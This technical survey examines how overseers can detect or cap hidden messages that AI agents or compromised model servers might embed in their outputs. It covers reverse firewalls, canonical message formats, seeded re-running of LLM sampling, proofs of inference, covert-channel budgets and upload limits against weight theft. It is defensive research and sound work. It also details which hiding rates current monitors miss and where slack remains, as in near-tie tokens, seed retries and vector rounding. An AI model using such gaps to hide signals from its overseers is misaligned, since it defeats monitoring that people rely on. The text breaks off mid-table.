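Some messages have to contain random values, so an intermediary can't set those values to a constant. Encryption is the main example. A tampered program could choose its supposedly random numbers to leak a secret, and the encrypted message would look normal. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) proposed a solution that doesn't require the intermediary to read the message or hold any key.

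A reverse firewall sits between a computer and the outside world and modifies what the computer sends and receives. It must meet three requirements: the protocol must still work, the protocol must remain as secure as an honest version even if someone has tampered with the computer, and the computer must not be able to leak anything through the firewall. The firewall meets the last requirement if an attacker who designs a tampered program can't tell whether the program behind the firewall is the tampered one or an honest one.

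The method relies on encryption that anyone can refresh. In the ElGamal scheme, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (gʳ, m × hʳ), where m is the message and g and h are public. The firewall picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m × hʳ⁺ˢ).

The receiver still decrypts m, but the firewall has replaced r with r + s, which is uniformly random whatever r was. This removes any payload hidden in the choice of r, no matter what key the agents share.

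The mathematics divides each message into the content m and the random number r, which is the clean separation that Anderson and Petitcolas required. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz contrast refreshing r with earlier work by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who allowed only one valid ciphertext for each message, in effect a canonical encoding. An overseer who has the input and the key can check a canonical encoding afterwards, whereas refreshing works only if the firewall is honest and its random numbers are good. If several firewalls run in series, only one needs to be honest.

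Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also show how to convert any protocol into one with a firewall that prevents leaks to an eavesdropper. This guarantee is less useful against colluding agents, because the payload's receiver is usually the other agent, not an eavesdropper. When a protocol's purpose is to deliver a message the sender chooses, no firewall can stop the sender from leaking to the receiver without breaking the protocol. Their model also excludes timing, so a real firewall would have to control when messages leave. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) extends the approach to secure messaging, but general text has no operation like ElGamal's that changes the wording and provably preserves the meaning.

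### The canonical interface

An intermediary can go further and pass on only what the receiver needs. In Pandey and colleagues' incident-routing test, the intermediary read the route from each message and replaced the whole text, including the summary, with one of 16 standard forms, one for each route.

The receiver takes the same route from the intermediary's version of the text as it would have from the original, even when that route is wrong. In 57,344 comparisons, the decision never changed. The intermediary doesn't need access to the private records.

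The first guarantee comes from counting. Let S be the sender's private state, C the message after the intermediary has standardised it, and K the number of permitted messages. A message can't convey more information than its own entropy, which is greatest when all K messages are equally likely. So

I(S; C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K.

For K = 16, the limit is four bits. The original replies could run to 96 tokens, so at Liu's estimate of 15 to 17 bits per token, they had room for up to 1,632 bits. Pandey and colleagues also allowed the message REJECT for text without a valid route, which raised K to 17 and the limit to 4.09 bits.

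If the 16 routes are equally likely, honest four-bit messages are uniformly random, so testing the bits would be useless. But the guarantee doesn't depend on such a test.

A sender could still misuse the four bits by sending a wrong route on purpose. Let ε be the share of messages with the wrong route. If the true route is R, an observer who knows R can predict the message except when there is an error. The remaining uncertainty consists of whether an error occurred and, if so, which of the other K − 1 messages replaced the right one. This limits what the message can reveal about anything besides the route:

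H(C | R) ≤ h₂(ε) + ε × log₂(K − 1),

where h₂(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For K = 16 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.081 + 0.039 = 0.12 bits. With no errors, it is zero.

Pandey and colleagues prove a tighter limit of 2ε for a single private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route. Consider one route, and suppose the sender makes all its errors when the private bit is 1. An error then reveals the bit completely. A correct message reveals little, because the bit is still 1 in a share (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε) of those cases, which is close to half when errors are rare. The information the receiver gains is at most

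f(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε) × h₂((1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε)).

The curve is 0 at ε = 0 and 1 at ε = 1/2. It is convex between those points, so it stays below the line 2ε. The limit of 2ε also holds for error rates above 1/2, because 2ε is then more than one bit and there is only one bit to learn. Averaging over the routes gives the same limit for the overall error rate.

An example with K = 16 routes shows that a sender can reach the limit. Suppose the routes are equally likely, and the sender handles 15 of them honestly but sends the wrong message on the last one whenever the private bit is 1. Its overall error rate ε is 1/32, or about 3%. Anyone who knows the true route learns the full bit on one message in 16, an average of 0.0625 bits per message, which is exactly 2ε. An overseer should check each route's error rate separately, because one route can be wrong half the time even when the overall rate is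 only 3%.

In the test, the sender that leaked by choosing among its own replies had 115 errors in 8,192 messages. It could therefore reveal at most 2 × 115/8,192 = 0.028 bits per message about the private bit. Allowing for sampling error raises this limit to 0.033 bits at 95% confidence.

A shared key doesn't weaken the guarantee. For each value of the key, the sender behaves like one without a key, so the limit applies with the sender's error rate for that value. If the key is independent of the private state, averaging over all its values gives 2ε again. The guarantee holds even for keyed senders that go undetected in an audit with a trusted record of every private state, because the intermediary has removed everything except the route.

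The table lists the drawbacks alongside the results. The two experiments used different tasks and hiding methods, so the rows show the trade-off in each experiment and are not a ranking.

| What the intermediary did | Hidden content afterwards | Effect on honest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote every reply | 1 of 104 payloads fully readable | Every reply goes through the rewriter |
| Rewrote replies flagged by a detector set for 1% false alarms | 103 of 104 payloads fully readable | Most clean replies pass unchanged |
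| Passed on only the route | Private bit read correctly in 49.95% of rounds, down from 100% | Routing accuracy stays at 98.60%, but the summary is lost |

Losing the summary is harmless only because this receiver never used it. Pandey and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for receivers that need free text. To estimate ε, the overseer also has to trust the intermediary and know the true routes for a sample of incidents.

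### Information in the choice of meaning

Perfect rewriting removes the entropy of a message's wording but leaves the entropy of its meaning. Pandey and colleagues credit later work by Motwani and colleagues with a corresponding limit, called semantic entropy, on what can pass through an ideal paraphraser.

A faithful paraphraser would therefore keep the towns in Anderson and Petitcolas's short story and the telltale tone of the loan summaries. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, recommends fixed templates and lists of permitted values for sensitive messages. It still says that no design can completely eliminate some channels, including the choice of one legitimate summary over another. Metere acknowledges that even if a system permits only one message, the sender can choose whether to send it.

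The canonical interface has a strong guarantee because each incident has exactly one correct route, so any payload must appear as an error. But many agent tasks have several correct answers. The agent that could report any of 1,024 equally good test cases, for example, can send its ten hidden bits without making an error.

An intermediary could remove those bits by choosing a test case itself, either at random or by a fixed rule such as taking the first in alphabetical order. This applies the reverse firewall's method to the content of the message. But the intermediary would need the full list of acceptable test cases and would have to know that they were equally good. Establishing this may require most of the work it had delegated to the agent.

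## Can re-running the sender show that nothing was added?

Unlike an intermediary that rewrites messages, an overseer who can repeat the sender's calculation doesn't need to know which differences matter to the receiver. If the overseer has everything that determines a message, as with the sensor's readings and a fixed encoder, only one message is correct, and comparing it with the message sent exposes any change. This works as well on random-looking bits as on English, because the overseer never has to judge whether a message looks normal.

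### One valid ciphertext

Cryptographers turned to this idea after revelations about mass surveillance. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly replaces a program's encryption algorithm. The replacement must reveal the user's messages to the attacker while producing output that the user can't distinguish from the real algorithm's.

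Like the tampered programs that reverse firewalls guard against, an algorithm substitution attack leaks information through its choice among the many ciphertexts (encrypted messages) that decrypt to the same text. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proves that these attacks are a special case of steganography and describes a universal attack that works on any encryption scheme whose ciphertexts have enough min-entropy.

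The defence is to give the sender no choice of ciphertext. In a scheme with unique ciphertexts, only one ciphertext decrypts correctly for a given key, message and counter. A tampered program must either send that ciphertext, which leaks nothing extra, or send something that the receiver can't decrypt to the right message. For anyone who knows the key, message and counter, the ciphertext has no min-entropy, so the universal attack has no alternatives to choose from.

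Re-running the sender protects an honest user from a dishonest program, but the user still chooses the message. An agent writes its own messages, so an overseer also has to check how the agent chose its words.

### How a seed fixes a model's words

Language models pick their words partly at random, using numbers from a pseudorandom generator. Anyone who has the generator's starting value, called a seed, can produce the same numbers, so the randomness need not prevent this kind of check.

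Suppose an agent has written "The test" and the model gives three options for the next token: "passed" (55%), "succeeded" (30%) and "worked" (15%). One common method lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "succeeded" covers 0.55 to 0.85. If the seed produces 0.62, the next token has to be "succeeded". A server that sends "passed" has not followed the calculation, even though "passed" is the likelier word and a perplexity filter would let it through.

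vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses another method, known as Gumbel-max. The seed gives every token a random bonus, the program adds the bonus to the token's score, and the highest total wins. With the same scores and the same seed, the same token always wins.

Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a procedure for checking a server. A trusted log records each input, output and seed. A separate verification server then feeds a logged exchange into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the probabilities at every position in a single pass. The verification server uses these probabilities and the seed to work out which token should have appeared at each position, and compares it with the logged one. Processing existing text this way is typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

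The verification server uses the logged tokens as context at every step, even where it would have chosen a different token. Otherwise a single early difference would change the rest of the text and make the comparison useless from that point on.

### Why honest runs differ

Even when nothing was added, two runs with the same seed don't always agree, because computers round their arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The chips that run language models add up long lists of numbers, and the order often depends on how many other requests they are handling at the time.

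The effect on the probabilities is tiny. If one machine puts the boundary between "passed" and "succeeded" at 0.5500 and another puts it at 0.5501, they choose different words only when the random number falls between those two values, which happens once in 10,000 draws. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when a calculation was repeated with the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

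Even so, most long replies contain a mismatch somewhere. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, repeated honest replies from four open-weight models. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match, but between 41% and 87% of replies had at least one mismatch. An overseer who demanded a perfect match would reject most honest replies from three of the four models.

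An overseer who tolerates these mismatches leaves the sender some choice of tokens. If 2% of the tokens in a 500-token message have two acceptable values, the sender can choose freely in about ten places and so convey up to ten bits, which is enough to encode the missile site.

### A limit of r bits per token

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft of a model's weights as a game. The attacker, who controls the server, has to smuggle out n random bits that stand for part of the weights. The bits and a seed are drawn, and the attacker writes a reply. The overseer checks the reply against the seed, and the attacker loses if it is flagged. Otherwise, an outside partner tries to recover all n bits from the reply. In the main version of the game, the partner also knows the seed.

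The overseer estimates the probability p that the honest process, with this seed and ordinary numerical noise, would produce the reply. For a reply of ℓ tokens, the overseer accepts it only if log₂(1/p) is at most r × ℓ, where r is a threshold in bits per token. Every accepted reply therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−rℓ). Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are at most 2^(rℓ) such replies, and the choice among them carries at most rℓ bits. The attacker's chance of success exceeds that of a blind guess by at most

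(2^(rℓ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

With r = 0.1 and 500 tokens, the overseer accepts at most 2⁵⁰ replies, so an attacker who tries to send 60 bits succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

The limit comes from a counting argument, so it holds for every hiding method and every key the two sides might share. It holds even if the overseer estimates the noise badly, as long as the estimated probabilities add up to no more than 1. A poor estimate causes more false alarms but doesn't let more bits through. The theorem also limits the false alarm rate, but this limit exceeds 100% for any threshold low enough to be useful, so the overseer has to measure the rate on honest traffic.

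The sender can hide less if the receiver doesn't know the seed. For this case, Rinberg and colleagues assume that a randomly scattered 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If each random number also depends on the tokens before it, and the sender can try only a limited number of continuations, the limit on hidden content is just over 0.02 bits per token.

They also consider a trusted server that releases each random number only after the sender has committed to the previous token. Their formula for this stricter arrangement gives 0.86 bits per token with the same figures, which is weaker than the limit the arrangement should improve on. The formula appears to assume that a token the sender can't control will be the opposite of the one the sender wants, when it should assume the token is random. With that change, the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token. An overseer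 who runs both agents can at least keep each agent's seeds from the other.

### How much gets through in practice

To apply the limit, Rinberg and colleagues count the acceptable tokens at each position. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, their estimate of what noise can explain wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token is among the model's eight most likely tokens before the seed is applied.

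| Class | Plausible with this seed? | Among the model's top eight? | Most the token can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Either | log₂ of the number of plausible tokens, often 0 |
| Suspicious | No | Yes | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | No | No | About 16 bits |

The tests covered four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic to hide data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

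The paper gives two different figures for this result's false alarm rate, which is the share of honest tokens that the test classes as dangerous. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The graphs of the results show false alarms in percent, which favours the lower figure. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one token classed as dangerous, compared with more than 99% at 1%.

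The 200-fold slowdown also depends on the rate used for comparison. An unrestricted token can carry about 16 bits, but a sender who used all of them would produce gibberish. If ordinary-looking text leaves the sender about 2 bits of choice per token, a limit of 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16) slows the sender by a factor of only 25. For small secrets, the limit itself matters more than the slowdown, because at 0.08 bits per token, ten bits fit into 125 tokens.

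### Adding up weak evidence

A sender who stays within the limit may still leave more mismatches than noise would. Karvonen and colleagues measure the mismatches with a score called Token-DiFR. For each token, the score is the gap on the overseer's machine between the highest total and the total for the token the sender sent. A match scores zero, a near-tie scores slightly more, and a token whose total is far below the highest scores a lot. Averaged over 300 tokens, the score distinguished a model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999.

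A score that ignores the seed is easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the rounded model's randomness so that its text was as predictable as the original's, a test of predictability did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked because hardly any of the many equally predictable texts match a particular seed.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that accumulates evidence across replies. It starts with a score of 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the reply has a mismatch that noise rarely causes, and by a number below 1 otherwise. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. An honest sender has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set it up.

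The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch because it can confine its changes to near-ties, where noise also causes mismatches in honest replies.

| Model | Highest hidden rate tested | Caught within 250 replies | Lowest hidden rate tested | Caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
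| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 bits per token | 100% | 0.007 bits per token | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | 0.010 | 6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% | 0.010 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 0.007 | 0% |

The last two models are noisier, which makes hidden content harder to detect. Honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens. At that length, the undetected attacker in the bottom row could send about 2,100 bits in 250 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may be too slow to steal a model's weights but are fast enough to leak small secrets.

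They also tried the rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed every attacker without the seed, whose tokens were all among the model's most likely, and it raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce about seven false alarms in 250 replies of 280 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence across tokens, so this rule is only one way to use their classes, and its failure doesn't affect their limit.

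### Removing the noise

The slack would disappear if the overseer could reproduce the rounding errors themselves. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these errors are rarely random. The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so the overseer only needs to know the order. Repeated runs on NVIDIA chips gave identical results, down to the last bit, when he kept five things the same:

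- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses;
- how the server divides the work among several chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the number of requests the server handles together at each step (the batch size).

Two physical chips of the same model gave identical results, except when the software let parallel parts of a calculation add to a running total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya found such "atomic" additions only in some programs for models with weights stored as small integers.

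The overseer doesn't need the same chips as the sender to re-run it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The full imitation covers only AI models with a simpler design than most leading ones, though Cankaya expects it to extend to the leading designs.

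Imitation is slow, so he proposes checking a random sample. With 3,200 checks, the overseer has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of records are false. The checks would take a few dozen processors running continuously, even for a model with 100 billion active parameters. But sampling is better at catching bulk theft than small payloads. If only one of a million messages carries ten hidden bits, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of including it.

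Even when recomputation is exact, a sender who controls the recorded facts can use them to choose its output. A choice among 64 batch sizes could carry up to six bits per step, although changing the batch size seldom changes the token. The seed is a greater danger, because a sender who can try 1,024 seeds and keep the output it likes best can convey up to ten bits in a message that matches its re-run perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries.

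Karvonen and colleagues expected statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use different chips and software. An overseer who runs all the agents can record Cankaya's five facts and require an exact match, but one who depends on several outside providers may have to accept some mismatch.

### Proofs instead of re-runs

Re-running an agent requires its weights, which a competing company is unlikely to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing its secret inputs, and the overseer can check the proof without repeating the calculation.

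*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proposes admitting a message to the agents' shared record only if it comes with a proof. A small program checks that the message has the required format, follows the current policy, uses public random numbers and links correctly to the previous message. It also checks the proof, which ties these elements together, and rejects the message if any check fails.

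When every turn had a proof, the median time was 27.53 seconds per turn. In another mode, only about one turn in six had a proof, and the median for turns without one was 0.327 milliseconds. If a proved turn still takes 27.5 seconds in that mode, the average across all turns is about 4.6 seconds. The unproved turns go through the other checks, but a sender that can predict which turns will need a proof can send its payload in the others.

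Tailor proves that the admitted messages leak at most what their approved content reveals plus an allowance for timing, tool calls, wording and actions in the outside world. The overseer has to justify that allowance separately. He also shows that if the policy leaves M equally acceptable meanings, colluding agents can convey about log₂ M bits per turn by choosing among them. A proof therefore can't stop them from conveying ten bits through a free choice among 1,024 test cases.

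The experiments are consistent with this. In tests with small open-weight models, a program that tried to recover the agents' hidden state beat the best guess by 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation, where agents had many valid options, but by only 2 points on summaries. In a comparison of simpler defences, enforcing a fixed format without any proof cut the advantage from 31.5 points to zero, so the tests give little idea of how much the proofs add.

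Tailor's proofs concern the rules for forming a message. Proving a large model's entire calculation takes much longer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a model makes one pass for every token it writes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds by giving up some certainty. The server commits to a record of the whole calculation that it can't alter later, then reveals a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. A single check may miss cheating, but repeated checks are increasingly likely to detect it. The method relies on different models leaving clearly different records.

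This is good evidence that a server ran the right model, but a sender may not need a different model to hide a payload. The sender could run the right model and then pick a different token from its output distribution. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in checks of internal states, including their own Activation-DiFR. These checks can confirm that a text passed through the model, but not that the model generated it. An overseer still has to check the choice of tokens against the seed.

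### Compressors and vectors

Most compression programs work with whole numbers, so rounding is not a problem. An overseer with the original data can run the same version of the program with the same settings and require every byte to match. Some newer compressors use a language model to predict the text, and the sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities or the receiver will decode the message wrongly. The overseer can therefore expect an exact match there too.

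When an agent writes a text and then compresses it, the overseer should check the two steps separately. One harmless difference in a token can change much of the compressed string, so comparing the final bytes can't distinguish it from tampering. The overseer can decompress the message, compare its tokens with those from a re-run using the same seed, and allow some differences. It can then compress the decompressed text again and require an exact match with the original message.

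Vectors are harder to check because rounding errors appear in their last digits. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests on embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. Changing the batch size altered individual numbers by about 10⁻⁷ in a 32-bit format and 10⁻⁴ in a 16-bit one. With one 8-bit method, they changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch.

Even the smallest of these tolerances leaves room for a lot of hidden content. Suppose an agent sends a vector of 4,096 numbers, each around 0.05, in the 32-bit format. Neighbouring values in that format are about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ in either direction allows about 54 values for each number. The choice among them can carry about 5.75 bits per number, or more than 23,000 bits per vector. By comparison, a 500-token text with two acceptable tokens at each of ten positions can carry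 only ten bits.

*Signed but Steerable* proposes comparing codes instead of the original numbers. The overseer recalculates the vector from the text and rounds it to the same coarse grid as the sender before comparing. Noise then matters only for numbers that fall almost exactly on the boundary between two codes. If the 4,096 numbers are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 and the grid has 256 steps, about one vector in two has such a number. The sender's freedom falls from more than 23,000 bits to about half a bit, provided the receiver gets only the codes.

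Suitable hardware can remove even the remaining variation between runs. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) reports that a small AI chip returned identical embeddings every time, whatever the batch size. Internal states that agents send each other come from similar calculations, so the same approach should work for them if the receiving agent performs well on rounded numbers.

### A payload the model itself produces

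If the model itself puts a payload into its messages, a re-run will reproduce the payload and match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. That limit is reasonable for their problem, in which an intruder has taken over the server and the model is not the source of the leak. When agents communicate, however, the concern is often that the model itself is the source. It may have learned a private convention in training, or its prompt may contain an instruction to signal.

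If re-running the sender reproduces a message exactly, the message contains no information beyond what is in the weights, the inputs and the seed. But the inputs may include a health record that the agent was supposed to keep private. A receiver who has never seen the record may then learn the diagnosis from the message, even though the overseer, who has the record, learns nothing new.

An overseer who can re-run an agent can test for hidden content by changing an input. For the incident reports, the overseer can change the private bit and re-run the sender with the same seed. The honest sender's message stays the same because its coin flip comes from the seed, but the leaking sender's extra bit changes because it copies the private bit.

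Re-running the sender also exposes one that disguises the private bit with a secret key, as long as the key is in the weights or inputs and so stays the same in both runs. Pandey and colleagues' proof that an audit can miss such a sender doesn't apply here, because it assumes the overseer only observes, and here the overseer intervenes.

If the message is identical for every possible value of a private fact, it reveals nothing about that fact, given that seed and the other inputs. A difference is harder to interpret, because changing one word in a prompt can alter a language model's phrasing by accident. The overseer would need many runs to distinguish such accidents from a signal. The overseer also has to guess which facts to change, and a payload that depends on several facts at once may appear only when they change together.

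## How should a monitoring design budget for bits it cannot check?

Most of the safeguards so far leave some bits unchecked. Re-running a sender can't settle every near-tie between tokens, and rewriting a message preserves the sender's choice among equally good answers. An overseer who can't remove these bits can still count them and decide whether the total is small enough to accept.

### The confinement problem

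Designers of shared computers faced the same decision in the early 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The customer can tell from wrong output that the service has done its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it leaks the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to make such leaks impossible, whatever the service does.

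Lampson thought an operating system could block leaks through files by fairly straightforward means. The service's bill is harder to secure, because the service's owner has to receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero takes more far-reaching measures. The service can also leak data by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program can observe as a slowdown. With suitable coding, any nonzero slowdown will carry data reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

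Lampson's complete solution is to let the customer determine everything the service puts into these channels. The owner publishes the prices, the customer works out the bill, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Re-running an agent relies on the same idea. To control the load on the machine, the operating system would have to impose a set pattern by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk traffic. That may be inefficient, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests bounding the channel's capacity instead.

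A bound covers only the channels someone has thought of, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system. He also required a confined program to have no memory between calls, because otherwise it could collect data and leak it later. Agents often keep notes from one task to the next, so an overseer who restarts the count of unchecked bits with each task will underestimate the leak.

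### How many bits per second are too many?

The US Department of Defense gave figures for tolerable leakage in its 1985 standard for secure computers. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of that standard, defines a covert channel as a channel that a program can use to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. It classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a computer that could leak data that fast could hardly be called secure.

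Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because many were so deeply built into a system's design that closing them would be expensive, and slowing them down would often slow honest users too. Where faster channels had to stay to maintain performance, administrators could audit their use. Systems were supposed to support such auditing, wherever possible, for any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

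What these rates permit depends on the size of the secret.

| Payload | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bits (one missile site among 1,000) | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| A terabyte of model weights | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

A channel that was acceptable in most settings could therefore leak a modern encryption key in about four minutes.

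Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, agree that nobody can completely eliminate such channels from practical high-security systems, but they object to judging them by capacity alone, because capacity describes only the long run. Suppose a channel sends its first bit in one clock tick, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks and ten bits in 1,023.

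"Covert Channels - Here to Stay?" proposes judging a channel by a "small message criterion" as well as by its capacity. The criterion states how many bits a system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. An overseer might decide, for example, that no one should be able to send ten bits within a week with 90% accuracy. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive secrets.

Moskowitz and Kang also show how much slowing a channel down can disrupt a system. In one type of secure database, a user with low clearance can update a record only if every user with higher clearance agrees. An accomplice with high clearance can signal a 1 by vetoing the update and a 0 by agreeing. The system could obscure the signal by making every user sometimes veto at random. The table applies their model to a database with 13 users besides the two accomplices.

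| Chance that each user vetoes at random | Hidden bits per attempt | Attempts needed for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

In the last row, the noise cuts hidden capacity per unit of time, the usual measure, by more than 99%, but honest updates take 211 times as long. The accomplices can still exchange about one bit in the time one update takes, so if the users have a fixed amount of work to do, the noise doesn't reduce the total number of bits the accomplices can exchange. An overseer should therefore measure hidden bits per unit of useful work as well as per unit of time.

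Noise works better if it doesn't obstruct honest users. Moskowitz and Kang's design, the pump, is an intermediary that stores messages going from low to high clearance and acknowledges each one after a random delay. It bases the delays on the receiver's recent response times, so honest senders wait about as long as they would anyway, while an accomplice has great difficulty sending even a short message quickly.

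### A budget for a team of agents

For agents, a simple budget is

hidden bits per day = messages per sender per day × residual capacity per message × number of senders.

Residual capacity is the number of hidden bits each message can still carry after a safeguard is applied. For a format with K permitted messages, it is log₂ K. For a re-run, it is the slack that remains afterward. If the overseer has no safeguard with a proven limit, it is the message's full capacity.

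Suppose 20 agents each send 500 messages a day, of 200 tokens each, and the overseer's safeguards leave room for 0.005 hidden bits per token. Each message can then carry one hidden bit, so together the agents can send 10,000 hidden bits a day. The rate of 0.005 is an illustration, but it is slightly below the lowest rates tested with the re-running monitor, which nearly always missed hidden content at those rates.

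| Payload | Tokens needed | Time for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, meaning "start now" | 200 | 9 seconds |
| Ten bits | 2,000 | 86 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | 51,200 | 37 minutes |
| A 100-megabyte adapter (a file that specialises a model) | 160 billion | 219 years |
| A terabyte of model weights | 1.6 quadrillion | 2.2 million years |

The same cap makes stealing the weights infeasible but barely delays theft of the key. To keep the team from leaking 256 bits in a year, the overseer would have to cut the residual rate by a factor of about 14,000. No cap above zero can rule out a one-bit trigger if the agents have already agreed on what it means.

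The times for the team assume that all the senders know the secret and can divide it up, and that the receiver sees every message. If only one agent knows the key, that agent needs about half a day to send it. The budget also grows in proportion to traffic. The square root law would justify a lower figure if senders imitated honest messages imperfectly, but an overseer can't count on that. A budget for message content is also incomplete, because agents can signal in other ways. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists communication between isolated tasks among the findings of its containment tests.

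An overseer may find it easier to make a short secret less useful than to tighten the cap. If the company changes its key every ten minutes, the agents can leak about 69 of the 256 bits before the change, leaving far too many to guess. They could leak the rest later, but the old key would open only old data. A one-bit trigger carries no secret that could expire, so the overseer has to limit what the receiver can do when it arrives, for example by requiring approval before the receiver deletes files or spends money.

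### Limiting what leaves the building

Caps are most useful for protecting a model's weights, because the weights are so large. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, first posted February 2024) proposes limiting the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Even an attacker who controlled all of those servers couldn't send out more than the limit.

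The idea is appealing because the overseer can count the bits without knowing what they mean. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with a single entrance for its cables, several independent meters on the outgoing line, and a line that physically can't carry data quickly. The meters can be simple devices with no internet connection. Someone would still have to keep leakage through other channels, such as the timing of messages, negligible. Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of ensuring relatively cheaply that an attacker would have to enter the building to get the weights, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

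The limit can't be lower than what customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by Roy Rinberg, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about the same amount of space. By these rough figures, a limit just high enough to serve customers would protect the model for about a day. The post notes that Anthropic has already introduced upload limits.

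One day is the worst case, in which the attacker uses all the outgoing bandwidth. A reader of the post objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to put the data into real replies, which leaves much less room. Greenblatt also suggests that the company could regularly shuffle the order of the model's internal units without changing what the model does. Pieces of the weights stolen on different days would then not fit together unless the attacker undid each shuffle.

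### Compression that helps the overseer

Greenblatt also suggested compressing the replies so that the limit could be lower. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they can be compressed. The company keeps its best model inside the protected area and puts copies of a weaker model, which it could accept losing, both inside and outside. An entropy coder compresses each reply using the inside copy's predictions, and the outside copy makes the same predictions to decode it. Weights are harder to compress than text, so honest traffic shrinks much more than stolen weights would.

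Rinberg and colleagues used the open-weight model Mistral-7B as the predictor and compressed chatbot replies to 18% of their original size, and to 9% after training small adapters for particular topics. They then asked the best model to rewrite its own answers as succinctly as possible before compressing them. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the size from 7.3% to 3.9%. The table shows the post's calculations from such results.

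| Method | Time to steal a 1 TB model, with 1 TB of traffic a day | Time to steal a 100 MB adapter, with 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
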